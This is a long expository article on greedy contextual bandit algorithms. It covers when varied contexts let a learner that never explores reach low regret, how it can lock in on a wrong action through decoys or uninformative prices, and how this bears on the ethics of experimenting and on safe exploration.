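# Learning from deployment without exploratory actions: when varied contexts are enough, and when they are not safe

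## What does it mean to learn from use without exploring?

Many systems that make decisions about people keep learning after release. A news site picks a headline for each visitor, a hospital's software suggests a drug for each patient, an online assistant picks a reply, and each system uses the results to make later choices. But the results cover only the choices the system made, so when a patient gets one drug, nobody finds out how that patient would have done on another.

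The standard mathematical model is the *multi-armed bandit*, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay differently. Bandit theory usually has the learner try some actions it does not think best, because otherwise it might never find out that it was wrong about them. Since about 2017, a smaller body of work has studied learners that never do this. Its central finding is that such a learner can sometimes still learn everything it needs if the cases it meets differ enough from one another.

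### The contextual bandit, round by round

In a *contextual bandit* the learner observes something about each case before it acts. Suppose a software company runs an online help service that can answer any question in two ways, with a short reply or with a detailed walk-through. Each round goes like this:

1. A user arrives, and the service observes a *context*, a vector $x_t$ of $d$ numbers. Here $d = 2$: the user's experience with the software and the urgency of the question, each on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for the average.
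2. The service chooses an *action* $a_t$ (bandit papers also say *arm*) from the $K$ available. Here $K = 2$.
3. The user rates the reply, and the service records the rating as the *reward* $r_t$, in points above or below its usual rating. It gets no rating for the reply it did not send.

The last step causes the trouble. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) contrasts a news site with an investor who buys one stock a day. The investor can look up how every other stock did, so they never need to buy one just to learn about it. The news site, like the help service, gets *bandit feedback*, which means it observes only the reward of the action it chose.

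Most of the models below also assume that contexts arrive independently, so that the reply to one user has no effect on who comes next. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, give trials of treatments for a non-infectious disease as a case that fits. (With an infectious one, today's treatment changes tomorrow's patients.)

### Regret

*Regret* measures what a learner loses by not knowing the best action for each context in advance. For every round, take the expected reward of the best action, subtract the expected reward of the action the learner took, and add up the differences over $T$ rounds:

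$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{a,t}\mid x_t]-\mathbb{E}[r_{a_t,t}\mid x_t]\Big)$$

Suppose that, unknown to the company, the expected rating of a short reply is 0.4 × experience + 0.2 × urgency, and that of a walk-through is −0.4 × experience + 0.1 × urgency. An experienced user in a hurry, with context (0.5, 1), would rate the short reply 0.4 on average and the walk-through −0.1, so sending the walk-through adds 0.5 to the regret. A novice with time to spare, with context (−0.5, 0), prefers the walk-through, and sending the short reply adds 0.4. Regret compares expected ratings, so the better choice adds nothing even if it happens to earn a bad rating.

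What matters most is how regret grows with $T$. The figures below set every constant to 1 and use natural logarithms.

| Growth of regret | Total after 10,000 rounds | Average per round | Total after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $T$ (linear) | 10,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| $T^{2/3}$ | 464 | 0.046 | 10,000 |
| $\sqrt{T}$ | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| $\log T$ | 9.2 | 0.0009 | 13.8 |

A learner with linear regret still makes mistakes but has stopped improving, so it loses as much per round in its tenth year as in its first. Regret in the other rows is *sublinear*, meaning that the average loss per round goes to zero. *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) calls such a learner "no-regret", which is slightly misleading because its total regret can still grow forever.

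For contextual bandits with linear rewards, Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020) report in *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* that a standard exploring algorithm guarantees regret of order $d\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can beat $d\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case. Logarithmic regret requires an additional assumption about the problem, usually a *margin condition*, which limits how many contexts lie close to the boundary where two actions are equally good.

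A logarithmic bound can be true but useless over a limited number of rounds if its constant is large. For the version without contexts, Slivkins derives a logarithmic bound with the difference between the two actions' mean rewards in the denominator. If the actions differ by 0.01, then log(10,000)/0.01 is about 920. But a learner that took the worse action in all 10,000 rounds would lose only 100.

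### The usual ways to explore

An *exploratory action* is one the learner takes for the information it yields, even though another action currently looks better. The simplest methods schedule these actions in advance. *Explore-first* tries every action a fixed number of times and then commits to the one with the best average, while *epsilon-greedy* takes a random action with some small probability in each round and the best-looking action otherwise. *Upper confidence bound* methods add a bonus to each action's estimated reward, shrink that bonus as data on the action accumulate, and take the action with the highest total. *Thompson sampling* draws one plausible set of parameters from the learner's current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if those parameters were true. *Contextual Multi-armed Bandit Algorithm for Semiparametric Reward Model* (2019) describes this procedure for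 linear rewards.

Exploring on a fixed schedule loses a lot of reward. For the problem without contexts, Slivkins proves regret of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, for explore-first and epsilon-greedy, compared with roughly $\sqrt{T}$ for methods that adapt their exploration to observed rewards. In the epsilon-greedy proof, the probability of a random action in round $t$ is $(K \log t / t)^{1/3}$, ignoring constants, where $K$ is the number of actions. With two actions, that is about 12 per cent in round 10,000. Half of those random picks land on the action that looks best anyway, so about 6 per cent of users at that stage get the reply that looks worse in the service's data.

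### The greedy algorithm

A *greedy* learner does none of this and always takes the action with the highest estimated reward. In the linear setting, the estimates usually come from *least squares*, which finds, for each action, the weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and observed rewards. Bastani and colleagues analyse the following version.

1. Start with an estimated weight vector $\hat\beta_a = 0$ for every action.
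2. Observe the context $x_t$ and compute the predicted reward $x_t^\top\hat\beta_a$ for each action.
3. Take the action with the highest prediction, breaking ties at random.
4. Observe the reward, and add the context and the reward to the record of the action taken.
5. Recompute that action's estimate as $\hat\beta_a = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y$, where the rows of $X$ are the contexts in its record and $Y$ holds the matching rewards. If $X^\top X$ has no inverse, because the recorded contexts do not yet point in enough different directions, leave the estimate alone.
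6. Leave every other action's estimate as it was, and go on to the next round.

Suppose that after some weeks the help service has inaccurate estimates of the weights, (0.3, 0.1) for short replies and (−0.2, 0.3) for walk-throughs. For the experienced user in a hurry, at (0.5, 1), the service predicts 0.25 for the short reply and 0.20 for the walk-through, so it sends the short reply and improves its estimate for short replies. For a novice with a mildly urgent question, at (−0.5, 0.2), it predicts −0.13 and 0.16, so it sends the walk-through and improves its estimate for walk-throughs.

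The service therefore collects ratings on both kinds of reply although it never ran a trial on anyone. This is *natural exploration*, in which a greedy learner gains information about all actions only because different actions look best in different contexts. It would stop if every user had the same context, because the service would then keep choosing one reply until that reply's estimated rating fell below the other's. Bastani and colleagues call sufficient variation in contexts *covariate diversity*. They prove that a greedy learner with two actions has logarithmic regret under this condition and a margin condition.

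### One set of weights or several

The help service keeps a separate weight vector for each kind of reply, so a thousand ratings of short replies do not change the estimate for walk-throughs. Bastani and colleagues use this *separate-parameter model*, in which the context describes the user and is the same for both actions.

Raghavan and colleagues work with a *shared-parameter model*. Each action comes with its own context vector, and one unknown vector $\theta$ sets the rewards of all of them. Suppose the service describes every candidate reply by its amount of detail and its reading time, and that users in general value these at $\theta$ = (0.5, −0.3). Today's short reply, at (0.2, 0.1), then has an expected rating of 0.07, and today's walk-through, at (0.9, 0.8), one of 0.21. A rating of the walk-through shifts the estimate of $\theta$, and with it the prediction for the short reply,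 which nobody has rated. (One rating pins down only one combination of the two weights, so the service still needs replies with different mixes of detail and reading time.)

Kannan and colleagues point out that anyone can turn separate vectors into a shared one by joining them end to end and padding the contexts with zeros. The user at (0.5, 1) becomes (0.5, 1, 0, 0) for the short reply and (0, 0, 0.5, 1) for the walk-through, and the true weights become (0.4, 0.2, −0.4, 0.1). For an algorithm that explores, the only drawback is that the problem has $K$ times as many dimensions. The zeros are a problem for a greedy algorithm, because a short reply always has zeros in the last two places, so its rating can never contain information about the last two weights. Kannan and colleagues accordingly find that a greedy learner with a shared vector can start with no data, while one with separate vectors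 needs a *warm start*, a stock of data on every action gathered beforehand.

### Why people want to avoid exploratory actions

The most common objection to exploratory actions is that they give the present user something that looks worse so that later users can have something better. Kannan and colleagues call it potentially "repugnant" to give a patient a drug that current evidence suggests is inferior, or even dangerous, to improve statistical estimates. Their other examples are lending and parole, and in parole, exploring would mean releasing someone whom the system rates as a high risk for violent crime. Bastani and colleagues give a commercial example, in which one badly chosen advertisement loses a customer for good.

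Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, applied three familiar principles of research ethics to the question: respect for persons, which means protecting users' autonomy; beneficence, which means minimising the risk to them; and justice, which means distributing that risk fairly. Justice is the least obvious concern for a bandit algorithm, but it matters because an uncertainty bonus steers trials towards the kinds of user on whom the service has the least data, who may well be minorities. Bird and colleagues considered the matter urgent because companies were already trying out autonomous experimentation on a massive scale, and because it extends to infrastructure such as transport and healthcare.

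There are also practical reasons not to explore. Raghavan and colleagues write that exploration at scale needs extra systems and the consent of managers, and that a system that only exploits is typically cheaper to design and deploy. Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues (2026) make the same case from marketing practice in *RIE-Greedy*. They argue that a team running a greedy system can put all its effort into the model that predicts rewards, because it has no exploration settings to tune and no theoretical assumptions to check.

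Sometimes users pick the actions themselves, so no engineer decides whether to explore. These users have little reason to try a doubtful option for the benefit of strangers. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, give the example of people who use an AI system and share their prompting strategies. Each person may experiment a little within a single task, but not for the sake of the next person. Together, such users behave much like a greedy algorithm.

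The ethical case for not exploring has a weakness, however, because a service that never experiments still imposes its current guess on its users. A post in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2015) uses the term "A/B illusion" for seeing risk in an experiment that compares A with B but not in a powerful person's untested decision to give everyone A. On this view, the experiment is sometimes more ethical, even without consent. Kannan and colleagues, who sympathize with the objection to exploring, concede that failing to explore can also be unfair, and cite work that blames it for unfairness in predictive policing. A greedy learner that settles on the wrong treatment spares each patient a trial but gives all of them the worse drug. The ethical argument for greedy learning therefore depends on the factual claim that the learner will find the right action without trials.

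### Safe exploration

In AI safety, the worry about exploration is less about fairness than about accidents. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) established the term "safe exploration" in the field by listing it among five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, though they noted that a sizable literature on it already existed. The problem is how to keep exploratory actions from having harmful or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh what the learner gains. For example, an office-cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Methods such as epsilon-greedy don't distinguish between the two, because they explore by picking actions at random, without regard to what could go wrong.

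A greedy learner automatically satisfies a literal reading of that definition, because it takes no exploratory actions that could do harm. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was concerned with more than whether an action is labelled exploratory. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), describes the idea more broadly, as limiting the undesirable behaviour or harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process. Its example is the self-driving car, whose makers advertise that they refine their software with data from vehicles already on the road. The broader definition covers a harmful action whether the learner took it as an experiment or because a bad estimate made it look best. This is more useful for a deployed system, so here safe exploration will mean learning about an environment while avoiding actions whose harm is unacceptable or impossible to undo.

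Regret cannot show whether a learner is safe while it learns, if only because it is a sum, which counts one loss of 50 points the same as a hundred losses of half a point. There are therefore two separate questions. The first is whether varied contexts can supply the information that would otherwise have to come from exploratory actions. The second is whether a system that learns this way from its own users is safe while it learns. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the other.

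## Why can a learner that never explores settle on the wrong action for good?

A single unlucky observation can make a learner that never explores settle on the wrong action for good. Suppose the help service has no contexts because it observes nothing about its users, and it records only whether each reply solved the problem. Short replies succeed 60 per cent of the time and walk-throughs 50 per cent. The service tries each kind once and is greedy from then on.

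With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the short reply fails and the walk-through succeeds. The estimated success rates are then 0 and 1, so the next user gets a walk-through. Later failures pull that estimate down towards 0.5 but never to 0, because the service has recorded at least one success. The estimate for short replies stays at 0, because nobody gets another short reply. Each walk-through loses 0.1 in expected reward, so expected regret is at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per round for ever. That comes to 200 after 10,000 rounds and 20,000 after a million. (It is "at least" because the service can also go wrong later, after a better start.)

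A greedy learner can correct an overestimate but not an underestimate. If the service overrates walk-throughs, it sends more of them and the results lower its estimate. But if it underrates short replies, it stops sending them and gets no further results that could raise its estimate.

### Why a longer warm start only partly helps

The service can still lock in on the walk-through after trying each reply ten times before turning greedy. This happens if the short reply does somewhat worse than usual during the warm start and the walk-through then stays above that level. It does not require all ten short replies to fail, which has a probability of only $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000.

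Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Bandit Social Learning* that after a warm start of $N_0$ tries of each action, the greedy algorithm has a probability of at least order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$ of never returning to the better one. This holds when the gap $\Delta$ between the two success rates is smaller than about $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. In that range, a warm start a hundred times as long makes the bound only ten times smaller. For larger gaps, the bound has an extra factor of $e^{-O(N_0\Delta^2)}$, so it falls much faster as $N_0$ grows. With a gap of 0.1, this faster fall starts at around 100 tries of each action, ignoring constants.

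The proof combines two events. In the first, the better action's average over the warm start falls slightly below the worse action's true success rate. This is quite likely when the gap is small, since an average of $N_0$ tries is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. In the second, the worse action's average never drops to that level, however long the learner runs, which has probability of order $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. The events involve the results of different actions, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply.

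A little optimism doesn't prevent this failure. The same theorem covers learners that value an action anywhere within $\sqrt{\eta/n}$ of its average after $n$ tries, where $\eta$ is a fixed number, and it gives a failure probability of at least $e^{-O(\eta)}$ when the gap is small. That bound does not shrink as the number of rounds $T$ grows. The standard upper-confidence-bound algorithm avoids the problem because its $\eta$ grows with $\log T$. Pessimistic learners do no better than greedy ones. On a review site, though, regret is only logarithmic if a constant fraction of customers are as optimistic as the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, because they keep trying the neglected product and everyone else reads their reviews.

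Even correct prior beliefs leave the learner exposed. Suppose that it starts with a prior under which it expects 0.6 from one action and 0.5 from another, and that nature really does draw the two success rates from that prior. Banihashem and colleagues prove that it never tries the second action with probability at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The argument is short:

1. Let $Z$ be the difference that the learner currently expects between the two actions. It starts at 0.1, and the learner tries the second action only if $Z$ falls to 0 or below.
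2. Bayesian updating moves $Z$ up and down but leaves its average unchanged. So the average of $Z$, taken at the moment of the first switch or at the end if there is no switch, is still 0.1.
3. Runs with a switch contribute 0 or less to this average, and runs without one contribute at most 1 each. The runs without a switch must therefore make up at least a tenth of the total.

In some of those runs the first action is better and the learner loses nothing. But Banihashem and colleagues show that expected regret grows linearly if the prior gives every combination of success rates a probability density above some fixed minimum.

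### Prices that teach nothing

Robbins pointed out the lock-in problem for bandits in 1952 and proposed scheduled experiments to solve it, according to the history in Keskin and Zeevi (2017), *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*. In control theory and economics, the hope that learning would happen without deliberate experiments lasted longer. It was a reasonable hope because the learner there sets a number, such as a dose or a price, and a known formula links the results of one setting to those of all the others. For example, a seller who charges 10 also learns something about demand at 12.

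In 1976 Anderson and Taylor simulated a learner that tried to steer an output to a fixed target. It re-estimated a linear model by least squares after every observation and then acted as if the estimate were exact. They conjectured that its estimates would converge to the truth. Lai and Robbins disproved this in 1982 with a case in which the learner's action can drift to the edge of the permitted range and stay there. Rothschild had already found that even a learner that follows the best possible policy may fail to identify the best action if it discounts future rewards, and he named this *incomplete learning*.

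*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) gives an example that can be worked by hand. A seller knows that one of two demand models is correct, but not which. At price $p$, a customer buys with probability $1.4 - 0.9p$ under model A and $0.8 - 0.3p$ under model B.

| Price | Chance of a sale under A | Chance of a sale under B | Expected revenue under A | Expected revenue under B |
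|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 (best if A is true) | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.33 (best if B is true) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

A price of 1 is an *uninformative price* because the demand curves cross there, making a sale equally likely under both models. It is the best compromise for a seller who gives model B a probability of two-thirds, though it is not the best price under either model. That seller charges 1, learns nothing from the customer's decision about which model is right, and so keeps charging 1.

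A seller who starts with a different belief can still end up stuck at that one. Harrison and colleagues prove that, with linear demand, the greedy seller's belief can approach two-thirds but never cross it. Suppose the seller starts with even odds. If B is true, the belief would have to cross two-thirds to reach the truth, so it always gets stuck. If A is true, their formula shows that it gets stuck half the time. Overall, greedy pricing stops learning in three cases out of four. In simulations, after 500 customers, the greedy seller had lost as much profit as about 27 customers would bring in at the ideal price, and the loss was still growing at a constant rate. A seller who charged an experimental price of 0.5 whenever the belief came within 0.3 of two-thirds lost the equivalent of about four customers' ideal profit over 2,000 customers.

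Greedy pricing does not always fail like this. For another pair of demand curves in the same paper, the price that looks best jumps from 0.87 to 3.12 as the seller's belief changes. The uninformative price, 0.95, lies in that gap, so the greedy seller never charges it and finds the true model exponentially fast.

den Boer and Zwart (2014), in *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, prove that greedy pricing can also fail when the seller must estimate two continuous demand parameters. Their remedy is a "taboo interval" around the average of past prices. The seller charges the best-looking price unless it lies in the interval, and the interval slowly shrinks. This brings regret close to $\sqrt{T}$. An uninformative price makes it hard to improve on that rate even for a seller who is willing to experiment. If it happens to be the optimal price, the seller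 can learn only by moving away from it and losing revenue, and *Multi-Product Dynamic Pricing in High-Dimensions with Heterogeneous Price Sensitivity* (2019) uses this conflict to derive a lower bound of order $\sqrt{T}$.

Keskin and Zeevi show that a greedy learner can avoid incomplete learning without deliberate experiments if it limits how much of its past data it uses for each estimate. Estimates from less data are noisier, which presumably keeps the settings changing. Fluctuations in the unknown parameter do not necessarily end incomplete learning, but a fast enough drift away from the uninformative point does.

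Changes in the seller's own situation can help too. *Learning to bid and bundle* (2026) recounts that a slightly modified greedy policy learns when the seller has limited stock and repeated selling seasons, because the best price varies with the remaining stock, which is in effect a context. The same paper describes a trap in advertising, where a seller who bids zero gets no clicks and therefore no evidence that bidding would have been profitable.

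### Decoys

The stuck help service and the stuck seller each act on a wrong model whose predictions are correct for the one action it recommends. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) turns this observation into a test for whether greedy learning works on a given problem.

The learner has a *reward structure*, a known list $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, $f^*$. Each candidate assigns an expected reward to every action. In every round, the greedy algorithm finds the candidate that best fits its data by least squares, then takes the action with the highest expected reward under that candidate.

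A candidate $f_{\text{dec}}$ is a *decoy* for $f^*$ if its best action $a_{\text{dec}}$ satisfies

$$f_{\text{dec}}(a_{\text{dec}})=f^*(a_{\text{dec}})<f^*(a^*),$$

where $a^*$ is the truly best action. In words, the decoy recommends an inferior action and predicts its reward correctly, so a learner that follows the recommendation never sees a result that contradicts the decoy. A problem with no decoy is *self-identifiable*: once the learner knows the exact expected reward of any inferior action, it can infer from the list that the action is inferior.

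Suppose the help service has narrowed its candidates to two. Short replies succeed 60 per cent of the time under one and 40 per cent under the other. Walk-throughs succeed 50 per cent of the time under both.

If short replies truly succeed 60 per cent of the time, the 40 per cent candidate is a decoy. Under it, walk-throughs are the better choice, and they succeed half the time, as it predicts. After one try of each reply, a single failed short reply is enough to make the decoy fit better, and the service then sends walk-throughs for good. If the true rate is 40 per cent, there is no decoy, because a service that wrongly favours short replies will send them, see them fail too often and switch. The same list can therefore be safe or unsafe for a greedy learner, depending on which candidate is true. A more informative list could remove the danger. If the company knew that the two success rates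 add up to 110 per cent, finding that walk-throughs succeed half the time would show that short replies do better.

For problems without contexts, the main theorem of Slivkins and colleagues has two parts. Let $K$ be the number of actions, $T_0$ the number of warm-up rounds, and $\Gamma(f)$ the smallest non-zero difference between $f$ and another candidate on any action.

- If the problem is self-identifiable, greedy regret after $t$ rounds is at most $T_0+(K/\Gamma(f^*))^2\cdot O(\log t)$, whatever the warm-up data.
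- If there is a decoy and the warm start has one observation of each action, then with some probability $p_{\text{dec}}>0$ the greedy algorithm takes $a_{\text{dec}}$ in every later round. Expected regret is therefore at least $(t-T_0)\cdot p_{\text{dec}}\cdot(f^*(a^*)-f^*(a_{\text{dec}}))$, which is linear in $t$.

The first half holds because a learner that keeps taking an inferior action gets an accurate average for it. Every candidate with the wrong average for that action then fits the data worse than the truth does. The best-fitting candidate must therefore have the right average, and by self-identifiability it must rank some other action higher, so the greedy algorithm stops taking the inferior one.

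The second half again uses two events. In the first, the warm-up observation of every action other than $a_{\text{dec}}$ is close to the decoy's prediction. In the second, the running average for $a_{\text{dec}}$ always stays close to its true mean, which the decoy also predicts. If both occur, the decoy remains the best fit in every round, and the learner collects no more data on the other actions. The events are independent because they involve different actions, and each has positive probability.

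### What contexts change

With contexts, the learner chooses a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to every context. A decoy must correctly predict how well its recommended action does in *every* context, yet recommend a policy that is worse overall than the best one. Suppose the service's model wrongly ranks walk-throughs as best for both novices and experts. The model is a decoy only if it correctly predicts how well walk-throughs do with both groups. If being wrong about short replies would also make it wrong about walk-throughs for experts, ordinary traffic will reveal the mistake.

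Slivkins and colleagues prove the same split between success and failure here. For $X$ possible contexts, of which the rarest arrives with probability $p_0$, regret in a self-identifiable problem is at most

$$T_0+\frac{(XK/\Gamma(f^*))^2}{p_0}\cdot O(\log t).$$

The second term of the bound is divided by $p_0$, so it grows as the rarest context becomes rarer. If the rarest kind of user is one in a thousand, this term is a thousand times what it would be with $p_0 = 1$. If there is a decoy, a warm start with one observation of each action in each context again leaves a positive probability of permanent lock-in.

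The result extends to problems where the learner observes more than a reward, including tasks that take several steps. In these problems, the greedy algorithm picks the model with the highest likelihood, and a decoy must reproduce the true model's whole distribution of rewards and observations under the decoy's own policy. Richer feedback can therefore eliminate decoys that match only the true average reward.

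### Which problems have decoys

For most types of bandit problem without contexts, a learner that never explores can settle on the wrong action for good in nearly every instance. Slivkins and colleagues examine several standard reward structures, rounding rewards and parameters to a grid so that the list of candidate reward functions is finite.

In a *linear bandit*, each action is a vector and its expected reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates. Suppose a reply has two settings, detail and formality, each between −1 and 1, with true weights of 0.6 and 0.2. The best reply is (1, 1), with an expected reward of 0.8. The weights (0.3, −0.1) are a decoy. Under them, the best reply is (1, −1), with a predicted reward of 0.4, which matches that reply's true expected reward. A service that keeps sending this reply learns only the difference between the two weights. The general proof also builds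 a decoy by flipping the sign of the smallest weight. In two dimensions, it covers all weights except those of nearly equal size.

A *Lipschitz bandit* makes the weaker assumption that two actions' rewards differ by no more than the distance between the actions. For any inferior action with a positive reward, the decoy peaks at that action, where it equals the true reward, and decreases in every direction as steeply as the assumption allows until it reaches zero.

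For *polynomial bandits*, where reward is a polynomial function of a single setting, the decoy is the true curve shifted sideways by one grid step and lowered until its peak touches the original curve. A learner that follows this decoy may lose little reward. For a quadratic with curvature $\gamma$ and grid step $\varepsilon$, it loses only $|\gamma|\varepsilon^2$ per round. A quadratic curve shifted by several steps is also a decoy if it stays within the permitted range, and a learner that follows it loses more.

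Linear problems *with* contexts can go either way. In the shared-parameter model, Slivkins and colleagues prove that no decoys exist if each action's possible context vectors span all $d$ dimensions and every combination of vectors across actions can occur. Whatever policy the learner follows, there is then always some context in which the chosen action's vector points in a new direction. After $d$ such directions, the learner has $d$ independent equations for $d$ unknown weights, so even a bad policy reveals the truth. (Separate weight vectors, padded with zeros, do not meet this condition, so the separate-parameter model needs its own argument.)

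Variation in only some dimensions may be useless. Suppose the help service adds video replies. A text reply has the vector $(z, 0)$, where $z$ is its level of detail and varies between −1 and 1 from case to case, while a video always has the vector $(0, 1)$. The true weights are (0.4, 1), so a video earns 1 and a text reply at most 0.4. If the service's estimate of the weights is (0.4, −1), it predicts −1 for videos and always sends text. Every rating of a text reply fits this estimate, because the second entry of a text reply's vector is always 0, so the ratings give no information about the second weight however much the level of detail varies.

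With Lipschitz rewards, contexts hardly help. A decoy exists whenever some policy earns a positive but less-than-best reward in every context, as happens in almost any such problem. The learner can infer little about distant actions from feedback on one action, however varied the users are. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that greedy learning appears to need both diverse contexts and a *parametric* model, one in which a few numbers determine all the rewards.

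### How much credit greedy deserves, and how bad failure is

When the greedy algorithm succeeds, it is because the problem is easy. Slivkins and colleagues consider any algorithm that stops following a policy once it can determine from its data, with high confidence, the policy's expected rewards and that the policy is inferior. This condition is very weak, and an algorithm can meet it without seeking information or favouring the action that looks best. They prove that every such algorithm has sublinear regret in a self-identifiable problem. An easy problem may be all that a company needs if it wants to avoid exploring, but it should not treat success in one product as a reason to trust greedy learning in another.

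The converse is false, because a problem on which the greedy algorithm fails may be very easy for an algorithm that explores. In the two-candidate example, if short replies truly succeed 60 per cent of the time, a service that explores would try a few more of them and learn that they are the better choice. Because they are better, trying them would not lower its expected success rate. Slivkins and colleagues use a pair of candidates with this pattern to show that the greedy algorithm can fail on the problems that are easiest for an optimal algorithm.

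The full theorem requires a finite list of candidates that includes the true one, which is not guaranteed in deployment. A partial version covers infinite lists, but only for problems with finitely many actions and no contexts. It requires either that self-identifiability hold despite small errors in the estimated rewards, or that there be a decoy that is not at the very edge of the list. Some problems satisfy neither condition.

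"Failure" also means linear expected regret for *some* warm start, so it includes cases where the guaranteed probability of locking in is minute. In the two-candidate example, the theorem's bound is $e^{-50}$, or about $2\times10^{-22}$, if its unspecified constant equals 1. The service locks in straight after the warm start whenever its average for short replies is below 0.5. With normally distributed rating noise of variance 1, as in the theorem, that happens 46 per cent of the time after one rating, 16 per cent after 100, and 0.08 per cent after 1,000. Over a million later rounds, the last figure alone contributes 78 to expected regret. The total is higher because a service that starts well can still lock in later, if its average for short replies drops below 0.5. Almost every service would lose nothing, but about one in 1,300 would lock in at once and lose 100,000.

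## How do varied contexts take the place of exploratory actions?

The help service without contexts locked in because nothing ever made it send another short reply. Differences between users can make it do so. Suppose the service has two replies, a separate weight vector for each, and users whose contexts spread evenly over a disk of radius 1 around the average user. The service sends the short reply wherever $x^\top\hat\beta_1 > x^\top\hat\beta_2$, which is on one side of a straight line through the centre of the disk. New ratings turn the line, but it always passes through the centre, so half of the users get each reply however wrong the estimates are. Even if the service has its two estimates swapped, and so sends every user the worse reply, it collects ratings of both replies from many different users and can use them to correct its estimates.

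Bastani and colleagues turned this picture into a theorem. For two actions and sufficiently varied contexts, it guarantees logarithmic regret with no warm start and no scheduled trials. (The first few actions are still essentially random, because the two estimates start out tied at zero.)

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem uses the separate-parameter model. Action $i$ has an unknown weight vector $\beta_i$, and taking it in context $X_t$ earns $X_t^\top\beta_i$ plus noise. The noise averages zero, and its large values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Contexts arrive independently from one fixed distribution. Three further conditions apply:

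- No context is longer than $x_{\max}$ and no weight vector is longer than $b_{\max}$, so one wrong choice costs at most $2x_{\max}b_{\max}$.
- The margin condition holds: for some constant $C_0$ and every $\kappa>0$, $\;\mathbb{P}\big[0<|X^\top(\beta_1-\beta_2)|\le\kappa\big]\le C_0\,\kappa$.
- Covariate diversity holds: for some constant $\lambda_0>0$ and every vector $u$, $\;\lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb{E}[XX^\top\,\mathbb{1}\{X^\top u\ge 0\}]\big)\ge\lambda_0$.

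The margin condition limits how many users have a small true difference between the two actions, because those are the users for whom it is hardest to tell which action is better. On the disk, with $\beta_1-\beta_2$ of length 1, users for whom the actions differ by at most $\kappa$ lie in a strip $2\kappa$ wide and at most 2 long. Its area is at most $4\kappa$ out of a total of $\pi$, so $C_0 = 4/\pi$, or about 1.27.

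Covariate diversity is a condition on the contexts that lie on one side of a line through the origin. With the contexts on the other side replaced by zeros, the average squared length of the contexts along any direction must be at least $\lambda_0$, whichever line and side are chosen. On the full disk, before any contexts are replaced, this average is 1/4 in every direction. A context $x$ and its mirror image $-x$ contribute equally to the average and lie on opposite sides of any line through the centre, so each side contributes half. The disk therefore has $\lambda_0 = 1/8$.

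The condition is strong because it must hold for every vector $u$. *A Linear Response Bandit Problem* (Goldenshluger and Zeevi, 2013) had studied nearly the same two-action problem with an algorithm that makes scheduled trials. That algorithm needs varied contexts only on the two sides of the *true* boundary, because the trials keep its estimates close to the truth. A greedy learner makes no such trials, and its early errors could put the boundary anywhere, so the contexts must vary on both sides of any boundary it might draw.

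### From varied users to accurate estimates

The first of the proof's four steps shows that the learner keeps taking both actions. A single context can contribute at most $x_{\max}^2$ in any direction, and the contexts on one side of the line must contribute $\lambda_0$ on average, so at least a share $\lambda_0/x_{\max}^2$ of all contexts must lie on that side. This holds whatever the current estimates are. On the disk, it guarantees that each reply goes to at least one user in eight, although the actual share is one in two.

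Frequent use is not enough on its own. If everyone who received a short reply had the same context, thousands of ratings would determine only one combination of the weights. The next step therefore looks at the matrix $\hat\Sigma_{i,t}$, the sum of $XX^\top$ over the rounds in which the learner took action $i$. By covariate diversity, this matrix grows in every direction by at least $\lambda_0/2$ per round on average, where the factor of one half allows for ties. A concentration inequality for random matrices then shows that the actual sum rarely falls far below its average:

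$$\mathbb{P}\Big[\lambda_{\min}(\hat\Sigma_{i,t})\ge\tfrac{\lambda_0 t}{4}\Big]\;\ge\;1-d\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda_0 t}{40\,x_{\max}^2}\Big).$$

For the disk, the chance of failure is at most $2e^{-t/320}$. This bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, for about the first 220 rounds, but it falls below 1 per cent after about 1,700.

The third step turns varied data into accurate estimates. Textbook results on least squares do not apply directly, because the learner's own past ratings decide which users rate each reply next. One unlucky rating of a short reply turns the line and changes who gets short replies afterwards. But the service commits to a reply before it sees the rating. Given everything that happened earlier, the noise in that rating still averages zero. The accumulated noise is therefore a *martingale*, a running total whose next step is zero on average, and such a total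 typically grows only like $\sqrt t$. The data matrix grows like $t$, and dividing one by the other leaves an error of order $1/\sqrt t$. More exactly, the probability that the data are varied enough and the estimate is nevertheless off by $\chi$ or more is at most

$$2d\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lambda_0^2\,t\,\chi^2}{32\,d\,\sigma^2x_{\max}^2}\Big).$$

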